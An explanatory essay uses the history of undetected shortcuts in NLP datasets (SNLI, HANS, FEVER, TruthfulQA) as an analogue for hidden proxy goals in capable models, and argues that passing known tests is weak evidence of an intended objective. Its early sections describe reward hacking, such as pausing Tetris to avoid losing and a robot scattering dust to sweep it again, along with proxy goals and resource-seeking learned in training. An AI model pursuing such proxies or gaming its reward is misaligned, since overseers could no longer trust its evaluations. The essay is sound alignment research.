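# Undetected dataset shortcuts as an analogue for hidden proxy goals in capable models

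## What are dataset shortcuts and hidden proxy goals, and why compare them?

A dataset shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in a particular dataset but is not part of the intended task. Language models have often learned such features and scored well because of them. A related idea in AI safety research is the proxy goal, which earns a system the same reward in training as the goal its developers intended but can lead it to act differently after training. Shortcuts are much better documented than proxy goals in capable models, and much of the evidence comes from a single task, natural language inference (NLI). This older record may therefore offer hints about how hard a hidden goal would be to find.

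In natural language inference (NLI), a model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) examined the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which contains about 570,000 such pairs. Their poster for the paper shows a pair whose premise describes an older man in a red cap painting the Golden Gate Bridge and whose hypothesis is "Nobody wears a cap." A reader reaches the correct label, contradiction, by noticing that the premise mentions a cap and the hypothesis denies that anyone wears one.

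A model can sometimes rely on a simple word association instead of comparing the premise and hypothesis. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) found in *HypoNLI* that 99.7% of the SNLI training hypotheses containing "Nobody" are labeled contradiction. A model that had learned only this association would label nearly all of these pairs correctly without the premise.

The association comes from the way people wrote the data. SNLI's makers showed crowd workers a photo caption and asked for three new sentences: one definitely true given the caption, one that might be true, and one definitely not true. Saying that nobody is there is a quick way to write a false sentence about a photo of people. Other habits left other patterns, such as sleeping people and cats in the contradictions. Gururangan and colleagues found that together these patterns let a simple classifier given only the hypothesis reach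 67% accuracy, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) reported similar results at about the same time in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, and argued that interesting inference should depend on both sentences.

Replacing the crowd workers with language models has not solved the problem. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) used the SNLI instructions to have GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral write hypotheses. Classifiers given only those hypotheses scored between 86% and 96%, while the same kind of classifier scored 72% on the human-written original.

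### Two rules that agree on the training data

Developers train a model on one set of examples and score it on a held-out test set, which contains examples not used in training. They usually create the two sets by splitting one collection at random. The test examples are new to the model, but they come from the same source and were written under the same instructions, so whatever habit made "nobody" a giveaway in the training set also makes it one in the test set. A high test score therefore rules out memorisation of individual examples but not reliance on shortcuts. Shortcuts show up under distribution shift, when the inputs a model receives differ systematically from those it trained on.

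In an invented example, two rules label sentence pairs as "contradiction" or "no contradiction". The intended rule compares the premise with the hypothesis. The shortcut rule assigns "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "nobody", and "no contradiction" otherwise.

| Input | Premise | Hypothesis | Intended rule | Shortcut rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A man in a red cap paints a bridge. | Nobody wears a cap. | contradiction | contradiction |
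| 2 | A man in a red cap paints a bridge. | A person is painting. | no contradiction | no contradiction |
| 3 | Three women hike through a forest. | Nobody is walking. | contradiction | contradiction |
| 4 | The street is empty of people. | Nobody is in the street. | no contradiction | contradiction |

If the training set contains only inputs 1 to 3, both rules make zero errors, so the training error gives no reason to prefer one over the other. A thousand more examples of the same three kinds would not change this, because the rules differ only on the fourth input.

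A held-out test can reveal the shortcut only if it contains inputs like the fourth. If such inputs make up a share *p* of the distribution, the shortcut rule's error rate is *p*, and a random test of *n* examples contains none of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With one such input in 10,000 and a test of 10,000 examples, that probability is about 37%. If the test does contain one, the shortcut rule still scores 99.99%, and few people would investigate a score that high. In a setting where 30% of inputs are of the fourth kind, the same model fails on 30% of all inputs.

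Most contradictions in SNLI itself do not contain "nobody", so the one-word rule would fail on the training data, and a shortcut that works there has to combine many weak cues. But there are real examples like the fourth input. Liu and colleagues give a pair in which a bare-chested man squeezes through a toilet seat and the hypothesis describes a gentleman with "no chest hair". The label is entailment, although 82.7% of the training hypotheses containing "no" are labelled contradiction. They collected test pairs in which every listed cue suggests a wrong label. InferSent, a sentence-encoding model trained on SNLI, got 58.9% of these right, compared with 97.2% of the pairs whose cues suggested the right label.

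*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the general account of this behaviour. It sorts decision rules by which tests they pass. Many rules fail on the training data. Some fit the training data but fail on a held-out test from the same distribution, which is ordinary overfitting. Shortcuts pass that test too, but fail under a distribution shift where the intended rule still works. The paper demonstrates this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were always in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy dropped to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to classify them by location.

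Geirhos and colleagues point out that at least three rules fit those images: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Varying the size of the shapes would expose a network that counted pixels, but not one that relied on location. Someone has to think of a rule before they can design a test like this for it.

When several rules fit the data equally well, a network's inductive bias makes it favour one of them. This bias is the combined effect of architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation method. A convolutional network could not have learned the location shortcut, because it processes every part of an image in the same way. The data also do not determine which rule is the "intended" one; that is, in the paper's words, "clearly in the eye of the beholder".

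### From rules to goals

The same ambiguity can arise over what a system is trying to bring about. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) consider a trained model that itself searches through possible plans and picks those that score well by some internal objective. They call the criterion that training rewards the base objective and the model's own criterion the mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever training happened to produce that performed well. They use the term proxy alignment for cases where the mesa-objective is a stand-in that tracks the base objective in training.

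Their simplest example is a maze. The agent earns 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn identical rewards in every training maze. A maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors corresponds to the fourth input. There, an agent with the proxy goal would skilfully steer to a red object instead of a door. In another of their examples, a cleaning robot has come to value the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor. This keeps floors clean until the robot gets a chance to scatter the dust and sweep it up again.

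A proxy goal can arise even when the reward has no flaw. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an agent that earned its reward if and only if it collected a coin, but learned to go to the end of the level instead. Such failures are usually called goal misgeneralization. They differ from cases where the reward itself leaves a loophole, such as the program Geirhos and colleagues mention that learned to pause Tetris so as never to lose.

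Developers train modern language models in stages, which adds a complication. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large amount of text. In fine-tuning, developers adjust it with narrower data or with rewards, often based on human ratings, to get the behaviour they want. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) assume that developers might build far more capable systems with the same two stages. They argue that one way such a system could acquire a misaligned goal is through spurious correlations between rewards and features of the environment. For example, many real tasks require acquiring resources, so training might consistently reinforce acquiring them for its own sake. They expect a wider range of training tasks to remove many of these correlations, though perhaps not all.

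How likely any of this is remains disputed. Hubinger and colleagues argue that proxies should be common because a limited training environment is compatible with many objectives, and only one of them is right. But the number of compatible objectives alone proves little, because training does not choose among them at random, just as the star-and-moon network did not choose at random among its three rules. An inductive bias could favour the intended objective as easily as a proxy. Hubinger and colleagues call their own work "still only speculative" and leave open whether trained models will contain an internal search of this kind.

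Dataset shortcuts and hidden proxy goals share a structure. In both cases, two candidate rules or goals produce the same outputs throughout training but different outputs elsewhere, so training performance cannot tell them apart. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls game levels that can tell two goals apart "distinguishing levels". Its method assumes that developers can train on these levels once they have identified them, and that the reward there reliably favours the true goal. The paper explicitly draws a parallel between the second assumption and research on spurious correlations. It also acknowledges that other assumptions may be necessary if no distinguishing levels are available before deployment.

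### The argument from the record

To certify a model, a developer would make a justified claim, with stated assumptions and error bounds, that it learned the intended objective. The history of natural language inference (NLI) suggests an argument against relying on a long list of passed tests, the obvious evidence for such a claim. The argument has three premises about what happened to researchers who tested for shortcuts.

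1. Their diagnostics found only anticipated shortcuts, those that somebody had described before testing for them. Unknown shortcuts, which no available test targeted, stayed unknown.
2. Stronger models used cues that weaker auditors missed. An auditor here is any person, model or procedure that searches a dataset or a trained model for unintended cues.
3. Clean results on challenge sets, test examples built so that a named shortcut gives the wrong answer, hid continued reliance on that shortcut inside the model.

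The conclusion is that passing the known tests is weak evidence that a capable model learned the intended objective.

Passing a test is weak evidence that a model has the intended objective if a model with a proxy goal would be likely to pass too. Suppose that a model with the intended objective always passes, and that the odds are even before testing. If models with a proxy goal pass only 5% of the time, a pass raises the probability of the intended objective to about 95%. If they pass 80% of the time, it rises only to about 56%. Each premise is a reason to think the 80% case is closer to the truth. A model can pass tests that cover only anticipated cues by using any other cue, a strong model can use more of those other cues, and a model may pass a challenge set even though it retains the cue the set targets.

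All three premises are empirical and could turn out to be false. A diagnostic that found a shortcut nobody had described would disprove the "only" in premise 1. Premise 2 needs cases in which a strong model demonstrably used a cue that a weaker auditor did not flag in the same data. A higher score for the stronger model would not be enough, since it might just be better at the task. Premise 3 needs evidence that intervening on the feature inside a model that had passed changes the model's output. Even if all three premises held for NLI, extending the conclusion from labels to goals would need a separate argument.

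This argument draws on several papers, none of which makes it in full. Geirhos and colleagues describe shortcuts and explain why tests on familiar data cannot expose them, but they discuss agents only briefly, through flawed rewards and the gap between simulation and reality. Hubinger and colleagues explain proxy objectives, but they do not base their account on evidence from NLI datasets. Ngo and colleagues come closest to connecting the two ideas when they trace misaligned goals to spurious correlations, but they focus on how such goals might arise and what a system might do with them.

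### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"Auditors found no shortcut" describes the result of a search. "There is no shortcut" is a claim about a dataset or a model, and it includes cues that no one has thought of. "The model learned the intended objective" is a claim about what drives the model's behaviour, including in situations absent from training. People easily infer the second claim from the first and the third from the second, but either inference can be wrong.

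In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built a dataset to show that a search can miss a shortcut that exists. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, so that the pair determined the label. With A in the premise, for instance, B in the hypothesis meant entailment, F meant contradiction and D meant neutral. Each code word appeared equally often with all three labels. When the input is only the code words, a classifier given just the premise or just the hypothesis can do no better than chance, while a model given both can score 100% without understanding anything.

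SNLI contains something similar. When Feng and colleagues also gave a hypothesis-only classifier the last noun of the premise, it solved 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. In one example, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added noun was "camera". The classifier correctly answered contradiction, and the most similar training examples had children smiling at cameras. A single noun looks useless to a human reader, and Feng and colleagues argue that it is infeasible to list every such possibility in advance. Deleting known cues may not solve the problem either. Gururangan and colleagues warn that removing every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word mostly in the other two classes, where it would become a new cue.

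A model doesn't necessarily rely on every cue in its dataset. *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference* (2019) reports that all 52 of the examined SNLI examples containing "Nobody" were labeled contradiction, but InferSent predicted contradiction with a probability of only 0.42 when the word was present. To establish that a model relies on a feature, researchers need to change the feature and check whether the output changes.

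A model can also rely on a shortcut only partly. Open-weight language models sometimes complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird", and *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) traces such errors to attention modules that promote the answer fitting the sentence without its "not". Switching off some of those modules largely restores the preference for the expected answer. The models already had a mechanism that handled the negation correctly, but the shortcut outweighed it, so no single rule describes what they learned.

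Even an ideal dataset would not be enough to prove a claim about a model's objectives. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a training environment in which pressing a button always lights a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else lights it, and the reward depends on the lamp. The delay shows that the light is being rewarded, because the reward arrives with the light rather than the press. But an agent whose goal is light and an agent whose goal is button presses will both press as often as they can and collect the same reward. An auditor who watches only what the agent does in training therefore cannot tell which goal it has.

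## How were the known shortcuts found?

In 2018 and 2019, researchers showed that models could score well on several widely used language datasets by relying on shortcuts. Some trained a classifier on part of the input, such as the hypothesis without its premise, to see whether it could still guess the label. This required only a guess about where the cues might be. Others wrote new examples on which a particular shortcut would give the wrong answer, which required a guess about the shortcut itself. This difference matters for premise 1, the claim that diagnostics found only shortcuts that somebody had already described.

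### Classifiers that never read the premise

The idea of hiding part of the input came from earlier work on other tasks. In Story Cloze, for instance, a model reads a four-sentence story and chooses the better of two endings. In 2017 Roy Schwartz and colleagues got the best results of the time with a linear classifier that ignored the story and used only the writing style of the endings. Poliak and colleagues cite this work as an inspiration for their hypothesis-only test, and Schwartz co-authored Gururangan and colleagues' paper. Both teams had reason to suspect that sentences written to fit a label may reveal the label.

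The test is easy to run. Researchers delete the premises from the training and test sets, train a new classifier on the rest, and compare its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that ignores word order beyond adjacent pairs. It scored 67% on SNLI and 53.9% on MultiNLI (MNLI), a follow-up dataset whose premises come from fiction, letters, telephone speech and other sources. Always guessing the most common label gives 35.4% on MNLI. Poliak and colleagues trained InferSent on the hypotheses and got 69.0% on SNLI and 55.5% on MNLI. The wider range of sources may have weakened the cues, but enough remained for both classifiers to score well above 35.4%.

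These accuracies show that the hypotheses contain cues, but not what the cues are. To identify them, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information between each word *w* and each label *c*:

PMI(*w*, *c*) = log [ p(*w*, *c*) / (p(*w*) p(*c*)) ]

The value is zero if the word and the label are independent, and positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance. The researchers added 100 to the raw counts so that very rare words would not top the list. Generic words such as "outdoors", "animal" and "instrument" were associated with entailment. Modifiers such as "tall" and "sad" were associated with neutral, as were clauses giving a cause or purpose. Length was also a cue. The median neutral hypothesis had 9 tokens (roughly, words), while 60% of the entailed ones had 7 or fewer.

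Some of these habits may have come from the instructions. SNLI's guidelines gave workers a sample premise about two dogs running through a field. The sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors", and the sample neutral sentence added that some puppies were running "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues think this example probably primed the workers to replace specific words with general ones and to add purposes.

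"Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data" also tested three models that read both sentences. The best, DIIN, scored 93.4% on the SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only classifier had got right and 72.7% on the rest. The paper concluded that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. But the examples the classifier got wrong might also be harder for other reasons, and 72.7% is well above chance.

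In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took examples that a partial-input model solved, edited the premise or other context so that the correct label changed, and checked whether a full-input model changed its answer. They found that full-input models did use the context, even when a strong cue in the rest of the input pointed to the original label.

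### A challenge set for word overlap

A hypothesis-only classifier cannot detect cues that depend on how the two sentences relate. Gururangan and colleagues had already reported one such pattern in SNLI, where the premise contained every word of the hypothesis in 8.8% of entailed pairs but in only 0.2% of the others. Two other groups published evidence in 2018 that models were using word overlap.

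In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) turned this suspicion into three exact rules and built a challenge set, HANS, to test whether models follow them. Each rule predicts entailment when the hypothesis reuses material from the premise in a particular way.

| Rule: a premise entails... | Premise | Hypothesis wrongly accepted | MNLI training examples for / against the rule | BERT's accuracy where the rule fails |
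|---|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words (lexical overlap) | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 / 261 | 16% |
| any unbroken run of its words (subsequence) | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 1,274 / 72 | 4% |
| any complete phrase in its grammatical structure (constituent) | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 1,004 / 58 | 16% |

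The counts overlap because each rule is a special case of the one above it. One reason to expect models to learn these rules was that MNLI contained few counterexamples. Even those might not have helped much, because in 133 of the 261 counterexamples, the premise contained a negation and the hypothesis did not. A model could get these right by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first.

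McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates per rule, five where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They filled each template 1,000 times, for 30,000 examples. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly, and used only verbs that occurred in the relevant constructions at least 50 times in MNLI. This made it harder to blame a failure on odd sentences or unfamiliar vocabulary.

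They trained four models on MNLI, including BERT, a pretrained language model that was then the state of the art. BERT got 84% on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, all four models scored at least 93% where the rules gave the right answer and at most 16% where they gave the wrong one. Since HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, random guessing would score about 50%. Scores far below that suggest that the models consistently followed something like the suspected rules, although results on HANS can vary between training runs of the same model. BERT wrongly answered "entailment" for every subject-object swap, such as from "The doctor saw the lawyer" to "The lawyer saw the doctor".

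The sentences were also somewhat hard for people. Crowd workers averaged 76% accuracy and three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers were about as accurate on entailment (75%) as on non-entailment (77%), so they do not seem to have been using the rules.

When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT scored close to 100% on HANS, so the architecture could do the task given suitable data. But adding examples could also create new shortcuts. In one experiment, every passive premise in the added data was paired with a hypothesis it did not entail. BERT then scored 0% on passive premises that did entail their hypotheses, probably because it had learned that a passive premise means non-entailment.

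### Negation in fact-checking and argument datasets

Researchers soon applied the partial-input test beyond NLI. FEVER is a fact-checking dataset in which each claim comes with evidence that supports it, refutes it or does not settle it. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019), Schuster, Shah and colleagues trained BERT on the claims without the evidence. It reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for always guessing one label. NSMN, the leading system that used the evidence, scored only about 8 points higher than BERT. RoBERTa, a stronger model, gained more from the evidence. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that RoBERTa scored 61.5% with the claims alone and 88.9% with both claims and evidence.

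Schuster and colleagues found the cues by ranking two-word phrases on their frequency and how strongly they predicted a label. Most of the top phrases for refuted claims expressed negation, such as "did not", "yet to" and "failed to". In the training set, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" were in refuted claims. The annotators had written false claims by altering true ones, and adding a negation is an easy way to do that.

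Another possible explanation was that BERT had learned which claims were false when it was pretrained on Wikipedia. To check, Schuster and colleagues trained two versions of InferSent on the claims, one with pretrained word vectors, which encode some world knowledge, and one with random vectors. They scored 57.3% and 54.1% respectively, so world knowledge seemed to explain only a small part of the result.

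They then built a test set that gives a claim-only classifier no advantage. One original pair has the claim "Tim Roth is an English actor" and evidence that supports it. The researchers wrote a second pair in which both the claim and the evidence call him American. Matching each claim with the other pair's evidence gives two more pairs, in which the evidence refutes the claim. Each sentence appears once with each label, so neither the claim alone nor the evidence alone can predict the label. NSMN's accuracy fell from 81.8% on FEVER's two-label development examples to 58.7% on the new pairs, and BERT's fell from 86.2% to 58.3%.

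This design removes every cue that lies within a single sentence, including cues nobody has named, but not cues that depend on both sentences. In the Tim Roth group, for example, the supported pairs share one more word ("English" or "American") than the refuted pairs, so a rule that counted shared words could still label all four pairs correctly.

The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, released in 2017, had a similar problem. Each item gives a claim, a reason, and two possible warrants, which are assumptions linking the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The model has to pick "Other search engines don't redirect to Google" over "All other search engines redirect to Google". Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found that BERT's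 best run scored 77%, three points below untrained people. The score made them suspicious because the task seems to need background knowledge that nobody had supplied.

Researchers looked at the items BERT found easy and noticed that it was using words in the warrants, especially "not". To measure how useful a cue was, they counted the items in which it appears in only one of the two warrants. The cue's coverage is the share of all items where this happens, and its productivity is the share of those items where the warrant containing it is correct. Across the dataset, "not" had 64% coverage and 61% productivity, but its productivity in the test set was only 52%. Picking the warrant with "not" and guessing on the other items would therefore score about 52% on the test set.

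BERT scored up to 71% on the test set when given only the warrants. The word "not" could explain little of that by itself, so the model must have been combining many cues. Niven and Kao found that BERT relied on "not" less than simpler models did, and they listed other predictive words, such as "is", "do" and "cannot".

They then balanced the cues by adding a copy of every item with the claim negated and the answer switched, since negating the claim makes the previously wrong warrant correct. Each warrant was now right once and wrong once. On the balanced test set, BERT's best score fell from 77% to 53%, and its average was 50%. Balancing did not remove every shortcut, however. When the training set also included negated items, models again beat chance, which Niven and Kao attributed to patterns linking the claims and the warrants.

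The dataset's makers had come close to finding the problem. In *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2017) added the reversed items to their training data, and their neural models then did no better than guessing. They took this as a sign that words and phrases alone were not enough to solve the task. Niven and Kao's results suggest instead that the models had been relying on words in the warrants, and that the added items cancelled those cues.

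### Did the tests find only what people suspected?

The gap between a dataset's release and the publication of its flaw ranged from about one to three years.

| Dataset | Released | Flaw | Published | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2015 | cues in the hypothesis | 2018 | 3 years |
| MNLI | 2017 | cues in the hypothesis | 2018 | 1 year |
| MNLI | 2017 | word-overlap rules (HANS) | 2019 | 2 years |
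| Argument Reasoning Comprehension | 2017 | "not" and other cues in the warrants | 2019 | 2 years |
| FEVER | 2018 | negation in the claims | 2019 | 1 year |

Technical difficulty does not explain these delays. Bill MacCartney had run a simple bag-of-words model on earlier inference datasets in 2009, and SNLI's creators could have trained a similar model on the hypotheses before releasing the dataset. Reading through the examples would not have been a good substitute because, as Feng and colleagues point out, these patterns show up only across many examples, each of which can look fine on its own.

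HANS fits premise 1 well, since McCoy and colleagues could test only for rules they had already described. The hypothesis-only test does not fit it, because its users had to suspect that the hypotheses contained cues but did not have to know which ones, such as the word "cat" pointing to contradiction.

The clearest counterexample comes from FrameNet Plus, one of the ten datasets that Poliak and colleagues tested. Each hypothesis copies its premise but replaces a word with a good or bad paraphrase. "That is the way the system works" might become "That is the way the framework works" or "That is the way the system creations". The dataset had few giveaway words, yet the hypothesis-only model scored 61.1%, compared with 57.5% for always guessing the majority label.

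To find out why, the researchers read 200 of the hypotheses. Of those the model had correctly called entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with only 20% of those it had correctly called not entailed. The model seemed to treat bad grammar as a sign of non-entailment. People already knew that the dataset contained many ungrammatical sentences, but the researchers identified grammar as a possible cue only after seeing the model's score. The evidence is modest, because the gain was under four points and nobody corrected the grammar to see whether the predictions changed. Still, it casts doubt on the word "only" in premise 1.

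A high score on part of the input does not always mean a dataset has a shortcut. On another of the ten datasets, the hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, beating the best published result of 80.6%. Some of its hypotheses were statements like "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", which anyone can judge without a premise. Researchers still have to decide whether a pattern reflects a flaw in the dataset or legitimate background knowledge.

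The hypothesis-only test also misses shortcuts that depend on both sentences. Poliak and colleagues' model did no better than the majority baseline on SICK, an inference dataset from 2014. But Gururangan and colleagues cite 2014 work by Alice Lai and Julia Hockenmaier, who found that negation, word overlap and hypernyms (such as "animal" for "dog") strongly predicted SICK's labels. A classifier that reads only one of the two sentences cannot measure the word overlap between them.

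Feng and colleagues built two datasets to show how extreme this can get. For the first, they copied each SNLI example three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. A model that reads the premise can score 100% by repeating it. A hypothesis-only classifier sees the same sentence with all three labels and can only guess. A premise-only classifier would catch this immediately, so they designed the second dataset, the one with code words, to defeat that test as well. The full code is as follows:

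| Code in premise | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once. If the nine combinations are equally common, neither code word alone carries any information about the label, so a partial-input test would not find the pattern even with a bigger classifier or more data.

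Even when a test finds a problem, researchers may be able to name only part of it. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) audited a popular corpus of real and fake news articles. A classifier that saw only the subject field scored a perfect F1 of 1.000 (F1 combines precision and recall), because real and fake articles never shared a subject label. Verma removed this field, thousands of duplicates, and the name of the news agency that had supplied the real articles. A classifier trained on the text still scored 0.981, down from 0.994. Deleting the 1,000 most heavily weighted words lowered the score only to 0.926. Verma attributes the remaining signal to differences in editorial style, spread over too many features to list. On a separately built collection of political claims, models trained on the corpus were barely better than chance at ranking true statements above false ones.

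Premise 1 holds in a weaker form. A diagnostic can reveal a shortcut that nobody has described, but only if the shortcut is in the part of the input that researchers chose to test and their classifier can learn it. A clean result does not rule out shortcuts elsewhere, so the wider argument is still supported. Researchers could therefore improve the tests by covering more of the input and more kinds of pattern. Some later methods try to do this by using weak learners to flag suspicious examples, so that researchers don't have to choose a part of the input first. The historical record cannot show how much such methods would still miss, because it contains only the shortcuts that people eventually found.

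### An audit of TruthfulQA in 2026

Researchers still find problems by running partial-input tests. Many developers use TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, to measure whether language models give true answers. In its original multiple-choice format, each question had one correct answer and several incorrect ones. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), reported that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% without seeing the questions. Many of the wrong answers were paraphrases of one another, so a test-taker could often pick the odd one out. TruthfulQA's makers responded with a version, described in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, that prevents this by giving each question only one true and one false answer.

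This removed the cue people had described, but not the others. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) audited the 790 question pairs in the new version. It reduced each answer to six numbers: how many negations it had, whether it opened with one, how much it hedged, how many words it had, how long the words were, and how often they repeated. A logistic regression classifier given only these numbers told true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Negation was the strongest cue. According to the paper's project page, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones.

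Part of this may be legitimate, since "No" is often the right response to a question about a misconception. But when Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write 131 new pairs in which the false answers had the style of TruthfulQA's true ones, their six-feature classifier got every pair wrong. They also removed the pairs that contributed most to the problem, leaving 476. On these, the classifier's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random true answer above a random false one, fell from 0.715 to 0.528, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

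That number offers limited reassurance, because the six features can miss many cues even within the answers. On SNLI, where the cues in the hypotheses are well known, the same audit gave an AUC of only 0.591. Other researchers had already fine-tuned a small language model on TruthfulQA's answers alone, and it reached 83% on the new version, though some of that may reflect knowledge of the facts. Namjoo and colleagues cite Feng and colleagues' warning about partial-input tests and say that a low score does not guarantee that their cleaned dataset is free of leakage.

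The audit also could not detect a cue that depends on the question. Suppose true answers usually repeated a noun from the question and false answers did not, but both kinds of answer matched in length, hedging and negation. All six features could then have the same distribution for true and false answers, and the audit would score near chance. A model that read the question could still use the repeated noun to choose the right answer, without knowing whether it was true.

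## Can a method find shortcuts that nobody has named?

Every test described so far began with a guess about a rule, a part of the input or a set of features to count. In 2020, several groups tried to work without such a guess. They reasoned that shortcuts are usually simpler than the task, so a small or briefly trained model should learn the shortcuts and little else. A shortcut can probably solve the examples that this weak model answers correctly and confidently, so researchers can train the main model to depend less on those examples without having to name the shortcut.

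### Why easy examples are suspect

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, tested the reasoning on coloured images of handwritten digits. In 99% of the training images, each digit appeared in its own colour. A network trained to name the digit got only 50.3% right on test images where colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4% for a network whose training images lacked the correlation. When they instead trained a network to name the colour, the correlation did almost no harm, and accuracy was 99.97%.

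The network relied on the other attribute only when that attribute was easier to learn than the target. Nam and colleagues call a correlation "malignant" if it lowers accuracy in this way and "benign" if it does not. They also found that networks learn malignant correlations early. The training error on images with the usual colour fell quickly to near zero, while the error on the exceptions rose at first and fell only later.

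Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, saw the same order in language. They added a number to the hypothesis in 30% of MNLI's training pairs, and in one version the number indicated the correct label in 90% of those pairs. They also made two test sets, one where the number always indicated the correct label and one where it always indicated a wrong one. Early in training, BERT scored 100% on the first and almost 0% on the second, which shows that its predictions then depended on the number and not on the sentences.

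### Two ways to use a weak learner

Utama and colleagues made their weak learner by training a copy of BERT on very little data, which for MNLI meant three passes over 2,000 random examples, about 0.5% of the training set. They looked for a copy that got 60% to 70% of the remaining training examples right and gave more than 90% probability to nearly all its answers. An early checkpoint of the main model would also have relied on shortcuts, but its probabilities were too close to an even split to mark any example clearly.

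They then ran this shallow model on the rest of the training set and recorded *b*, the probability it gave to each example's correct label. A shortcut may solve the examples where *b* is near 1, while those where *b* is near 0 are confident mistakes and may be counterexamples to a shortcut.

One way to use *b* is example reweighting. Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, which for a single example is −log *d*, where *d* is the probability the main model gives to the correct label. Reweighting multiplies this by 1 − *b*:

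loss = −(1 − *b*) log *d*

An example with *b* = 0.95 gets a twentieth of its usual weight, while one with *b* = 0.05 keeps nearly all of it.

The other way is product of experts. For each label *j*, it multiplies the two models' probabilities, rescales the products so that they add up to 1, and computes the loss from the result:

combined probability of label *j* = *d*ⱼ*b*ⱼ / Σₖ *d*ₖ*b*ₖ

Only the main model changes during this training, and developers discard the weak learner afterwards. If the weak learner already gives the correct label a high probability, the product is also high, so the main model learns little from the example. If the weak learner is confidently wrong, the main model has to learn to outweigh its prediction.

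Sanh, Wolf and colleagues also used product of experts in *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (2020), but they limited the weak learner's size instead of its data. They trained TinyBERT on all of MNLI. TinyBERT has about 4 million parameters (adjustable numbers), compared with BERT's 110 million. It reached 67% accuracy, and BERT reached 84%.

### How hard each example pushes

Sanh and colleagues worked through the case of two labels, where the effect is easy to calculate. Let *m* and *w* be the main model's and the weak learner's logits for the correct label. A logit is a score that the function σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns into a probability, so a logit of 0 means 50% and a logit of 2.94 means 95%. Multiplying the probabilities and rescaling them is the same as adding the logits, which gives

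loss = −log σ(*m* + *w*)

gradient with respect to *m* = σ(*m* + *w*) − 1

The gradient is negative, so training raises *m*, and its size measures how hard the example pushes the main model towards the correct label.

| Weak learner's probability for the correct label | *w* | Push when the main model is undecided (*m* = 0) | Push when the main model gives the correct label 95% (*m* = 2.94) |
|---|---|---|---|
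| 95% | 2.94 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 5% | −2.94 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The middle row matches ordinary training, because adding a logit of 0 changes nothing. In the top row, the weak learner has already solved the example, so the push almost disappears. In the bottom row, the push nearly doubles and stays strong even after the main model has learned the answer. With *m* = 2.94, an ordinary example gives a push of 0.05, and one that the weak learner gets confidently wrong gives a push ten times as large.

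If the weak learner has learned to treat "nobody" as a sign of contradiction, a pair like "The street is empty of people" and "Nobody is in the street" falls in the bottom row. Training then strongly pushes the main model to find another way of labelling the pair.

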